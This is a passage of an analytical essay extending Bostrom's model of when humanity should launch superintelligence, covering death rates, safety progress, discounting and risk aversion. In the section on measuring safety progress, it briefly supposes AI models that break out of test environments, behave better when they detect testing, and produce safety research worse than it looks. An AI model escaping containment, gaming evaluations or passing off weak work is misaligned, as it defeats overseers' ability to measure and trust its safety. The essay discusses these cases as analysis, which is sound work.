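Solving for p gives a threshold of h/(h + r). If h is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk is below 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 38 years. Replacing h with the 2.5% yearly chance that an average person dies raises the threshold to 19.2% and shortens the wait to about nine years. Bostrom's threshold is slightly lower, at 18.6%, because people in his model still die occasionally after a successful launch. In Binder's model, a safe launch ends the danger permanently.

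The nine-year and 38-year waits follow from the same beliefs about AI and differ only in which deaths count against delay. New births replace the people who die each year, so those deaths hardly affect humanity's chance of survival, but on the presentist view they are the main reason to hurry.

### How dangerous would a launch be today?

To use the model, we need a value for p0, the chance that launching now would kill everyone. The available estimates are of other probabilities. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question.

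In Bostrom's model, with progress of 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if p0 is above about 10%. A person who used the median estimate as p0 would launch at once, while one who used the mean would wait a little over two years. Someone who gives every respondent's estimate equal weight should use the mean, because expected life in the model falls linearly as p0 rises.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is answering. The same 2026 paper reports a mean of 50.5% for a similar question, asked of the audience at a public event on AI and extinction at Harvard University before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample, and the question was worded slightly differently.

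In a more recent Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), carried out in May and June, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario is much closer to what Bostrom means by a launch. These experts' estimates for extinction should be lower, since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions alive.

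*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the question from the 2023 survey. The median was 10%, and nine in ten answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, since the models learned from much of the same human writing.

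All these forecasts cover a future in which people keep working on safety, whereas p0 is the risk of launching with today's knowledge. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) illustrates the difference with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Ord's estimate already assumed a serious effort to prevent one. McAleese argued that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have been much more dangerous, and guessed the risk at 50%.

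By this reasoning, an expert who gives a 10% chance of extinction might think that launching today would carry a 30% or 60% risk. But the 2023 question also counted permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so the risk of extinction alone may be lower than the answers suggest. Nobody knows how large either correction is.

### Why nobody has measured safety progress

The rate of safety progress, r, is even harder to estimate. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so researchers can't count how often launches go wrong, as engineers can with rockets. Any value for r is therefore a guess about how quickly the probability of a launch going wrong is falling.

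McAleese guessed that each year of safety research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so 50 years of work would bring it from 50% to near zero. He gave several reasons why the true rate is unclear. Progress may slow as researchers use up the easiest ideas. More people are joining the field, which should speed it up, though large fields can become less productive per person. Research also becomes more useful closer to launch, because scientists can then study systems like the one they will have to control.

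His numbers make a good test of the presentist rule. With a 50% risk, a year's wait costs the average person 1.25 percentage points in the chance of a long life (2.5% times one half), and research gives back only one. The extra year of ordinary life is worth less than a tenth of a point, so a presentist should launch at once. McAleese, who wanted to reduce the total risk to humanity's future, compared the same one-point gain with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which add only about 0.0001 points a year. If those were the only other dangers, humanity should clearly wait. (He thought that threats from other new technologies could be much larger.)

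He also expected the risk to fall in a roughly straight line, while Bostrom assumes that it falls by a constant fraction, so each year removes less risk than the last. Suppose the risk is 50% and the first year of research removes two percentage points. The best wait is about 16 years if research keeps removing two points a year, but about seven if it keeps removing 4% of the remaining risk. Because the first year is the same in both cases, even a perfect measurement of its progress would not show which wait is better. Bostrom's later models let the rate vary between stages of development.

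Tests of current AI systems can't settle the matter either. Suppose a developer's new model breaks out of a closed test environment in 4% of trials, down from 40% for last year's model. If extinction risk had fallen by the same proportion, safety progress would be 90% a year and the launch threshold would be about 1%.

But such a test would cover only one kind of misbehaviour, in a system that is not yet superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. The new model might also do better simply because it detects that it is being tested.

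Developers might also overestimate how fast safety research is progressing, especially if AI systems do much of it and some of their work is worse than it looks. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and developers believe research is cutting it by 10% a year, when the true rate is 5%. They would launch after 9.4 years, thinking the risk had fallen to 19%, when it was about 31%.

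## Death rates and the cost of waiting

In Bostrom's model, how much people lose by waiting depends on the mortality hazard m0, which he sets at 2.5% a year to match the 40 years that people have left on average. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die next year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the population, so the model's initial death rate is more than three times the real one.

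Both numbers can be true of the same population. People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, and most of their deaths are decades away because most people are young or middle-aged and death rates climb steeply with age. Assuming a constant hazard moves many of those deaths earlier, because it gives everyone, including small children, about the same yearly risk of death as a 70-year-old in a rich country.

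Economists call this assumption "perpetual youth", after a 1985 model by Olivier Blanchard in which people die at a constant rate and never age. It simplifies the mathematics because people at any age have the same number of years left on average. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), which extends Blanchard's model to include extinction risk, calls it elegant "even if not fully realistic".

The assumption is harmless in the now-or-never choice, where the formula uses only the average number of years people have left. But it matters a great deal when launch can be delayed, because the loss from a year's delay depends on how many people die that year.

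### The launch threshold at the real death rate

The formula for the launch threshold still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as m0 is the death rate at the moment being considered. How long the survivors would have lived without AI does not affect the threshold, since they will get the launch anyway.

With safety progress of 10% a year (r = 0.105) and the real death rate, the threshold is

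p* = (0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.1054) = 6.1%

Bostrom's death rate gives 18.6%. If the risk today is 20%, the best wait is then

t* = ln(0.20/0.061)/0.1054 = 11.3 years

compared with eight months in his table.

But 11 years is too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise above 0.76% as they age. The world's death rate changes slowly because births keep adding young people, but the presentist view counts only people alive today. If their death rate starts at 0.76% and rises by about 3.7% a year, they have 40 years left on average, which matches both known facts. The best wait is then 8.3 years, and the risk at launch is 8.3%.

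The table compares Bostrom's waits with the waits under this rising death rate, which are not in his paper.

| Yearly fall in risk | Death rate | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Constant 2.5% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 1% | Rising from 0.76% | Launch now | 7.5 years | 24.5 years |
| 10% | Constant 2.5% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | Rising from 0.76% | 8.3 years | 14.9 years | 18.2 years |
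| 50% | Constant 2.5% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | Rising from 0.76% | 4.1 years | 5.4 years | 6.0 years |

The more realistic death rate adds 1.5 to 10 years to every wait in the table except one. Bostrom's general pattern still holds, since no wait lasts a century and slow progress still favours launching at once when the risk is 20%. His claim that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years is less well supported.

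The launches are also safer. If the risk is 50% today and falls 10% a year, people would launch when it reached about 10%, compared with 19% under Bostrom's death rate. Fewer people would die during a long wait. Over 9.4 years, about 8% of the people alive today would die, compared with 21% under his constant death rate.

When the risk is already low, removing a percentage point of it is worth a delay of about five months at the death rate Bostrom assumes, and about 17 months at the real death rate.

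Critics of the paper have mostly attacked its ethics and have not challenged its 2.5% death rate. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum version, came close to doing so by complaining that the paper really takes the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". DaystarEld was objecting that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence, but the description also fits the death rate fairly well, since the paper gives everyone the rate of someone around 70.

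### Thresholds by age

The threshold also varies from person to person. The simplest way to calculate it is to hold the hazard constant at one divided by the years a person has left. Someone with 60 years left then has a hazard of 1.7% and, at 10% progress, a threshold of 13%. Someone with nine years left has a hazard of 11% and a threshold of 51%.

These figures have the same flaw as the one for the whole population. A 20-year-old with 60 years left has less than a 1.7% chance of dying this year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that launch is supposed to bring, since Bostrom took m1 from people of about that age. In a model that counts only length of life, that person loses nothing by waiting a year, so the threshold is about zero.

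The table's figures for older adults are based on a death rate that doubles every eight years and reaches 5.5% at age 80, which is roughly right for rich countries. The last column gives the best wait for someone who cares only about their own life expectancy, allowing for the rise in their death rate as they age.

| Age | Years left | Threshold with a constant hazard | Real yearly death rate | Threshold at the real rate | Best wait if the risk is 20% |
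|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 13% | 0.07% | About 0% | 24 years |
| 40 | 40 | 19% | 0.17% | 0.9% | 14 years |
| 60 | 22 | 30% | 1.0% | 8% | 5 years |
| 80 | 9 | 51% | 5.5% | 34% | Launch now |

Even the 80-year-old's threshold falls, because the average death rate over their nine remaining years is well above the rate in the first year. But the correction is far larger for younger people. With a constant death rate, a 40-year-old would wait eight months, like Bostrom's average person, but with a realistic one they would wait 14 years.

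A 20-year-old does best to wait 24 years. By then the person is 44, with a death rate of about 0.24%, and the risk from AI has fallen to 1.6%, too low to justify further delay. In the surgery analogy, a young patient whose heart condition will not become dangerous for decades can wait while surgeons improve their skills.

More than half of the people alive today are under 40, so by this calculation most people would do best with a longer wait than the 8.3 years that is optimal for the population as a whole. Older people shorten the optimal wait because they account for most deaths each year. Whether their interests should take priority is a question of fairness that the formula does not settle. These figures also leave out a reason for young people to want an earlier launch, which is that life afterward might be much better as well as longer.

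*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* presents an earlier model that also used death rates by age. Its simulations used US actuarial tables, started in 2023 and had a median date of 2034 for AGI. If humanity survives AGI, the model gives an 80% chance that ageing will eventually be solved, after an average of five years. For its pseudonymous author, born in 2001, the simulations gave a 10% chance of dying before AGI arrives, a 35% chance of dying because of AGI, and a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved. For anyone born after about 1970, dying because of AGI and living to see ageing solved were the two most likely outcomes.

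With those numbers, an unsafe launch is a much greater danger to a young person than a late one, and the author concluded that working on safety was a much better choice than speeding AI up, even for most purely selfish people. The balance changes with different inputs. The author also tried a median date of 2056 for AGI and a risk that starts at 15% in 2023 and falls to 1% by 2060. For most people, the chance of being killed by AGI was then only 1% to 4%, and dying before AGI was one of the two most likely outcomes.

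### If medicine improves before launch

In the models so far, death rates change only because people grow older. Bostrom also uses a more elaborate model to consider what happens if the rates themselves shift at about the time AGI becomes possible. In the version described here, AGI already exists but developers have not yet deployed it. Safety research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year from then on. The model also assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life before it, that people discount the future, and that extra years lose a little of their value as lives get longer.

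He compares his usual death rate of 2.5% with a fall to 1/1,400 (about 0.07%), the rate he expects after a successful launch, and with a rise to 5%. The best waiting times are below.

| Yearly death rate before launch | Discount rate | 20% initial risk | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.07% (1/1,400) | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 24.7 years |
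| 0.07% (1/1,400) | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 41.2 years |
| 5% (1/20) | 3% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.0 years |

In the second row, ageing has in effect been cured without superintelligence, so launching can no longer lengthen anyone's life. People still launch within 25 years because they expect life afterwards to be twice as good and do not want to wait for it. In the simpler model from earlier, where only length of life counts, m0 would equal m1 and the threshold would be zero.

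Bostrom gives two reasons why the fall in deaths does not lengthen the waits more. One is the 3% discount rate. A benefit that arrives a year later loses 3% of its value to discounting and another 2.5% because some people die before they get it. If deaths fall to almost nothing, the total drops from 5.5% to 3.1%, so a 97% fall in mortality reduces the loss from a year's delay by only 44%. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the remaining loss is about half as large, so the waits in the third row are much longer.

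The other reason is that most of the safety gains come early. At Bostrom's rates of progress, research cuts an initial risk of 80% to about 42% after 1.3 years and 32% after 6.3 years, but only to about 26% by year 18. Waits of 1.3 and 6.3 years appear so often in the table because research slows suddenly at those points, and waiting has to do much less harm before it is worth continuing into the next stage.

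An expected medical breakthrough can justify a longer wait for AGI even before the breakthrough arrives. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then make sense to launch after 50 years of safety research, when the risk from AI has become minimal. People would face the present death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the other 45, which adds up to the same risk of death as 9.5 years at the present rate.

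We can check this with the simple model, using a 20% risk, 10% yearly progress and Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, which we assume drops by 90% after five years. Launching after 50 years then gives people an expected 1,145 years of life, which is more than the 1,121 from launching after eight months but less than the 1,181 from launching after about 24 years.

This case also shows that the launch threshold can give the wrong date when death rates are going to fall, so people have to compare whole plans instead. The risk reaches the threshold after eight months, while the death rate is still high, and under the rule people would launch then. They do better to wait through the next four years, because the death rate will soon drop and fewer people will die during each further year of waiting.

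As DaystarEld noted, Bostrom models the pace of safety research in eight scenarios but gives no probability for life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that it is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

In the simple model, waiting five years to find out whether the therapy works is worthwhile if it has at least roughly a 31% chance of success. If it works, people then wait for the best launch date and get 1,181 years. If it fails, they launch at once and get 1,094 years, 27 fewer than if they had launched after eight months. Few experts would give a 90% cut in death rates within five years a chance anywhere near 31%. With the real death rate of 0.76%, though, waiting five years would be the right choice anyway.

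### Wars, pandemics and other catastrophes

In the comments on the forum version, Bostrom counted a big nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a global breakdown of order among the dangers of waiting, along with old age and disease. Such disasters matter greatly to people now alive even if humanity eventually recovers. A war that killed half the world and left the other half to rebuild would count for little in a model that considers only extinction, but on the presentist view it is half as bad as extinction.

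We include such dangers in the death rate m0 by multiplying the yearly chance of each catastrophe by the share of people it would kill. A 1% yearly chance of a war that kills half of humanity adds 0.5 percentage points, which raises the death rate from 0.76% to 1.26% and the launch threshold at 10% progress from 6% to 10%.

This assumes that a successful launch would end the danger. The danger is a reason to launch sooner only to the extent that superintelligence would reduce it. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If it could not, the same 0.5 points would have to be added to m1 as well, life expectancy after launch would fall to 175 years, and the threshold would be 5.8%, slightly lower than with no risk of war at all.

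The yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI would have to be about one in 130 to match the present death rate from ordinary causes. A far smaller chance matters if the only goal is humanity's survival. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder pointed out that if this chance never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous the AI is, because otherwise something else is bound to destroy humanity.

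AI could raise the background risk before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, destabilise politics or provoke a major war. He thinks if death rates change dramatically around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, which is a reason to keep any delay short.

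The last row of the table above shows how much the best wait shortens when the death rate doubles to 5%. It falls from 6.3 years to 2.6 for an initial risk of 80%, and does not change for an initial risk of 50%. Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest. It looks even more modest considering how far 5% is above the real death rate. At 5%, about 410 million people would die each year, more than six times as many as now, and in many cases people would still have good reason to wait a year or more.

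A greater danger from existing AI could have a stronger effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a period of rapid AI progress, when the newest system may already be dangerous and pausing prolongs people's exposure to it. Under the paper's main assumptions, a month's pause at the start of that period raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 12% in relative terms. Later months help less, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good. By then, the current system is so dangerous that keeping it longer adds considerable risk, and there is little risk left that further research could prevent.

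That result depends on the dangerous system staying in use during a pause. If developers could also withdraw it, people would be exposed to less risk and a late pause might be worthwhile again. Bostrom's model also favours waiting longer when the world is safer. He wrote in the comments that if we could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the interests of existing people would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

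## Discounting the future and improving the quality of life

In Bostrom's model, people would eventually launch AI even if medicine had already stopped ageing, because they discount the future and expect life after launch to be twice as good. When Bostrom adds only discounting to his model of safety progress, the launch is delayed. When he also adds a large enough improvement in the quality of life, discounting brings the launch forward.

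### Keeping mortality out of the discount rate

The discount rate leaves out the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, because the mortality hazards already cover it. Counting that chance twice would greatly lower the acceptable risk. Suppose people value a benefit due next year 3% less than the same benefit today, and 2.5 percentage points of that reflect the chance of dying first. Their pure time preference is then 0.5%, and with quality of life unchanged they should accept a risk of up to 81% in the now-or-never choice. Using the full 3% as the discount rate would reduce that limit to 44%.

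Including mortality in the discount rate would also wrongly apply today's death rate to the years after launch. A successful launch lowers mortality but doesn't change the discount rate, so the model would keep discounting people's later years as if they were still ageing.

Other kinds of uncertainty need the same care. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, gives the example of a voucher for dinner in a year, which is worth less than dinner tonight because the restaurant might close or your tastes might change. Nobody disputes that it is rational to value the voucher less for these reasons. In the launch models, doubt about whether long life will ever arrive belongs in the chance of success, and a danger that begins after launch belongs in m1.

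### The break-even risk with discounting

With a constant hazard m, the rest of a person's life is worth q/(m + rho) discounted, quality-adjusted years. Launching now is therefore better than never launching if

p < 1 − (q0/q1) × (m1 + rho)/(m0 + rho)

At a 3% discount rate, 40 more years of ordinary life are worth about 18 discounted years, and 1,400 years are worth about 33. The second life is 35 times as long but only 1.8 times as valuable, because nearly all its value comes from the first century.

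The table gives the break-even risk for the discount rates and quality ratios that Bostrom uses. He does not publish the break-even risks with discounting, but they are consistent with his tables. For example, with 3% discounting, equal quality of life and no safety progress, his table shows that it is best to launch at a 20% risk and never to launch at a 50% risk.

| Discount rate | Quality of life unchanged | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
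|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

Discounting also makes enormous lifespans matter much less. At a 3% discount rate, even a life that never ended would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, so longer life alone can't raise the break-even risk above about 45%. A 1% chance of living a million years justified a 99.6% risk of extinction without discounting, but it justifies a risk of less than 1% at the 3% rate.

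Discounting makes quality of life much more important, because people enjoy a better life from the day of the launch, and the early years are discounted least. Doubling quality of life raises the break-even risk by less than two percentage points without discounting, and by 28 points at a 3% discount rate.

### The general launch threshold

When waiting makes AI safer, we can again compare what people gain and lose from one more year. Write V for the value of life after a successful launch, which is q1/(m1 + rho). A year of waiting gives people q0 of ordinary life and adds r p V by lowering the risk. It costs them (m0 + rho)(1 − p)V, because some die before the launch and everyone else gets its benefits a year later. Setting the gains equal to the loss and solving for p gives

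p* = [m0 + rho − (q0/q1)(m1 + rho)]/(m0 + rho + r)

The launch threshold is the break-even risk from the table multiplied by (m0 + rho)/(m0 + rho + r). Since the break-even risk can't exceed 100%, the threshold can't exceed that fraction. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, the maximum is 34%. The threshold is 15% if quality of life stays the same, 25% if it doubles and 32% if it becomes ten times as good.

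Even an unlimited benefit would not justify launching at once at a risk of, say, 50%, because a larger benefit also makes it more valuable to improve the chance of success. If a year of research removes a tenth of a 50% risk, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%. Mortality and discounting reduce the value of the benefit by about 5% over the same year, so waiting is better however large the benefit is. At a 20% risk, the chance of success would rise only from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. This is less than the loss from waiting, so people should launch.

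In Bostrom's model, a greater improvement in quality of life shortens the best wait, but the effect levels off. With a 50% risk, 10% progress and 3% discounting, the best wait is 11.3 years if quality of life stays the same, 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. By his formula, even an unlimited improvement would shorten the wait only to 3.6 years.

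All these thresholds use his death rate of 2.5%. At the actual current rate of 0.76%, they fall to about 5% if quality of life stays the same, 16% if it doubles and 24% if life becomes ten times as good. Fewer people die during a year's delay at the lower rate, so the case for an early launch depends much more on how good life would be afterwards. A healthy 20-year-old, who has almost no reason to hurry in order to live longer, would have a threshold of about 11% if launch doubled the quality of life.

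### When impatience brings the launch forward

Discounting has two opposite effects on the best launch date. It favors a later launch because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain, so they take more care to survive the next few decades. But it also favors an earlier launch because it makes people reluctant to wait for a better life. Bostrom notes that the second effect is stronger if quality of life would improve enough.

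The table shows the best wait for a 50% risk with 10% yearly progress and for an 80% risk with 1% yearly progress. Bostrom publishes two thirds of these waits, and the rest follow from his formula.

| Risk today and yearly fall | Life after launch | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling 10% | Same quality | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | Twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
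| 50%, falling 10% | Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | Same quality | 14.3 years | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | Twice as good | 12.9 years | 21.9 years | 27.1 years | 31.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | Ten times as good | 11.7 years | 4.1 years | 3 months | Launch now |

If life after launch is twice as good, a higher discount rate shortens the wait at 10% progress and lengthens it at 1%. Bostrom doesn't say how large the improvement has to be for discounting to change direction, but we can find out by differentiating the launch threshold with respect to rho. A higher discount rate raises the threshold, and so hastens the launch, if

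q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

The required ratio is about 1.23 at 10% progress and 3.4 at 1%. A ratio of 2 lies between them, so raising the discount rate moves the launch date in opposite directions in the two rows for doubled quality. The condition does not include the discount rate, so within each row the direction is the same whether the rate starts at zero or at 5%.

The rule comes from the extreme case of someone so impatient that only the present moment matters. Launching changes the value of that moment from q0 to (1 − p)q1, so this person would launch at any risk below 1 − q0/q1. That is 50% if quality doubles and zero if it stays the same. Discounting moves everyone's threshold towards this figure. If quality doubles, the threshold without discounting is 19% at 10% progress and 70% at 1% progress, so discounting raises the first towards 50% and lowers the second towards it.

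Bostrom concludes that discounting by itself rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. His table for a 3% rate, which he calls medium, only partly supports this. In 12 of its 49 combinations of risk and progress, people should wait at least 29 years or never launch. The longest wait is 825 years, for a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year. That is effectively the same as never launching, since at his death rate about nine of the 8.2 billion people now alive would live to see it.

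### Is it rational to care less about your own future?

Bostrom includes pure time preference because decision-makers are sometimes assumed to have it, not because he argues that they should. *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* contrasts social scientists, who generally treat it as rationally permissible, with the many philosophers who do not. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* describes equal concern for all parts of one's life as a rare point of agreement between leading Kantians and utilitarians. John Rawls, for example, agreed with Henry Sidgwick that whether an event comes earlier or later is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it.

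In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines a man called Proximus who often postpones pain even though he knows the delay will make it much worse. Proximus thinks clearly and has no doubt that the pain will come, but he cares less about it while it is far away. Parfit says the best objection is that a pain is no less painful because it comes later. But an egoist, who cares only about their own interests, can't use this objection, because a pain is also no less painful when someone else feels it. Proximus can ask why an egoist may consider who feels a pain if he may not consider when he will feel it.

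That reply is weaker against a presentist, who gives a stranger's pain the same weight as anyone else's. A presentist can therefore still raise the objection that the egoist has to give up.

Another of Parfit's cases makes it harder to say that timing never matters. You wake up in hospital, unable to remember the previous day. Either you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or you will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours. If that is rational, it can be rational to care about when a pain happens, and a critic of Proximus has to explain why we may treat past pain differently from future pain but may not treat near pain differently from distant pain. One answer is that we can't change the past. Parfit replies that prisoners facing torture they can't prevent still dread it, and are greatly relieved when it is over.

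Podgorski examines the charge that time preference is arbitrary. He imagines a man who would rather have a painful operation on a Tuesday without anaesthetic than on a Monday with it. The preference seems defective, but it is not inconsistent. We can call it irrational only if we assume that preferences need reasons, which David Hume denied. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides. He considers only pleasures and pains, so even a settled answer might not apply to the length of a life.

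If pure time preference is irrational, the discount rate should be zero and the break-even risk returns to 97% or more. Someone who doesn't discount the future then accepts a much bigger gamble than someone who does, because centuries of life keep their full value. The discount rate matters less when people can wait. At 10% progress, raising it from zero to 3% lowers the threshold from 19% to 15% if quality of life stays the same, and raises the threshold from 19% to 25% if quality of life doubles.

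Real impatience is also less steady than the constant discount rate in Bostrom's model. People discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, so their preferences can reverse as an event approaches. Parfit describes deciding to rip a plaster off his leg in five minutes, then easing it off slowly when the moment comes. Bostrom mentions a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water, whose behaviour would imply a discount rate of around 50% a minute if the rate were constant. People with this kind of impatience could set a launch date, postpone it when it arrived, and do the same at every later date. A constant rate rules out such reversals, but it is not clear that its defenders can call the swimmer irrational. *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant* argues that anyone who thinks it permissible to favour the near future should also permit time preferences that are inconsistent.

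### How much better could life become?

Bostrom calls a quality ratio of 2 a small difference and a ratio of 10 a large one, but he offers no evidence for either. He expects superintelligence to bring great abundance as well as health, and thinks life afterwards would plausibly be immensely better.

Better health alone probably can't double the quality of an average life. If an average year of life now has a QALY weight of 0.8, perfect health for everyone would raise quality by a factor of only 1.25.

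A 1998 study by J. Tsevat and colleagues, which Bostrom cites for another purpose, suggests an even smaller gain. The researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. For those patients, excellent health would make life no more than about 9% better (12 months divided by 11). Survivors who answered again a year later would give up even less time. Some patients may simply have disliked the idea of trading away any of their life, but the answers are hard to reconcile with better health alone doubling the quality of life.

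Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as greater wealth, more free time or better relationships. A ratio of 2 means that a person with 40 years left would be willing to exchange them for 20 years in the world after launch, and a ratio of 10 means they would accept four years. Few people who enjoy their lives would agree to only four years, though it might appeal to someone in constant pain. The ratio depends on how much better a person's present life is than being dead, so it can be very high for people whose lives are barely worth living.

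Some people might not see the new world as an improvement. One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper objected that people want things the calculation leaves out, including a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds, and that most users already don't understand how most technology works.

Another reader raised the possibility that survivors end up in inescapable servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's formula excludes lives worse than death because it requires both quality weights to be positive. Suppose a launch that everyone survives has an 80% chance of making life twice as good and a 20% chance of making it five times as bad as present life is good. If both kinds of life last equally long, the average quality is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6. At a 3% discount rate, this lowers the break-even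 risk of extinction from 72% to about 7%.

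## Diminishing value of extra years and extra income

If people discount the future at 3% a year and a successful launch would make life twice as good, launching now is better than never launching as long as the risk of extinction is below 72%. That figure is based on the assumption that twice as many quality-adjusted years are worth twice as much. Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives this way. He writes that few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once, and that they might refuse even if the prize included an extra $10,000 or an extra year of life.

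Extra income also loses value, usually much faster than extra years of life do. Bostrom and Jones both use gamma for the rate at which value falls off, but Bostrom applies it to years of life and Jones to consumption, so the two values aren't comparable. With a gamma of 2, people in Bostrom's model would accept no risk for an immediate launch, while in one of Jones's cases they would accept a 29% risk.

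### Risk aversion over years

Bostrom first adds up the discounted QALYs a person can expect, X, and then converts the total into utility:

u(X) = X^(1 − gamma)/(1 − gamma)

Utility rises in proportion to X when gamma is zero, but when gamma is 0.26, his main value, doubling X multiplies utility by only 1.67.

Let X0 be the QALYs people can expect without a launch and X1 the QALYs they can expect after a successful one. A failed launch today leaves them with none. Launching now is therefore better than never launching if

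p < 1 − (X0/X1)^(1 − gamma)

With a 3% discount rate and doubled quality of life, X0 is 18.2 and X1 is 65.1. The table shows the resulting break-even risks and the best waits when research removes 10% of the risk each year. The break-even risks are not in Bostrom's paper. The waits come from the paper, except for those in the last row, which follow from its formula.

| Risk aversion over years (gamma) | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk is 20% | 50% | 80% |
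|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 0.15 | 66% | 2 months | 7.7 years | 11.9 years |
| 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.35 | 56% | 1.9 years | 9.0 years | 13.0 years |
| 0.8 | 23% | 5.7 years | 11.8 years | 15.3 years |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the overall picture. That is fair for the waits, which grow by less than six years even in the bottom row, but much less so for the now-or-never choice, where the acceptable risk falls by two thirds and tends to zero as gamma approaches 1.

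Launches also become a little safer. If safety progress is 10% a year, people with no risk aversion launch once the risk has fallen to 25%. With a gamma of 0.26 and an initial risk of 50%, they wait until it has fallen to 20.6%. If progress is 50% a year, the risk at launch falls from 5.3% to 4.2%.

Risk aversion matters more when safety research is slow. At 1% progress and a 50% initial risk, people with no risk aversion would launch immediately, while those with a risk aversion (gamma) of 0.26 would wait 4.4 years and those with 0.35 would wait 7.1 years.

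### Where the estimates come from

Bostrom takes his values for gamma from health economics, where researchers have estimated how the value of a life grows with its length. They often fit a power function, in which value is proportional to the number of years raised to an exponent. The exponent is typically between 0.65 and 0.85, and subtracting these two figures from 1 gives gammas of 0.35 and 0.15. Bostrom cites a 2005 study by Bleichrodt and Pinto, who fitted both power and exponential functions, and a 2006 study by Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues, in which the power function predicted people's choices best.

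One way to judge these values is to ask how large the prize for heads would have to be for someone to accept the earlier coin flip. Someone with a gamma of 0.26 would accept if heads multiplied their remaining QALYs by about 2.6. With a gamma of 0.35 they would need a factor of 2.9, and with 0.8 a factor of 32. Many people would surely refuse to risk immediate death on a coin flip for three times their remaining life. If they would still refuse after careful thought, their gamma is higher than any value Bostrom uses.

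His gamma values may also be too high for this use. The studies estimated how the value of a life grows with its length in ordinary years, but he applies the result to years he has already discounted. Discounting alone makes the value of a life grow less than proportionally with its length. At a 3% rate, 40 certain years are worth only 1.55 times as much as 20. The power function alone gives a ratio of 1.67 for a gamma of 0.26 and 1.57 for 0.35, so a 3% discount rate reduces the value of extra years slightly more than the highest gamma he considers. Using both probably counts some of the same caution twice.

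If we drop the discounting and keep a gamma of 0.26, the break-even risk is about 96% if quality of life doubles and 93% if it stays the same. So discounting, which many philosophers think is irrational, lowers the acceptable risk far more than risk aversion does at these values.

### Whether the past counts

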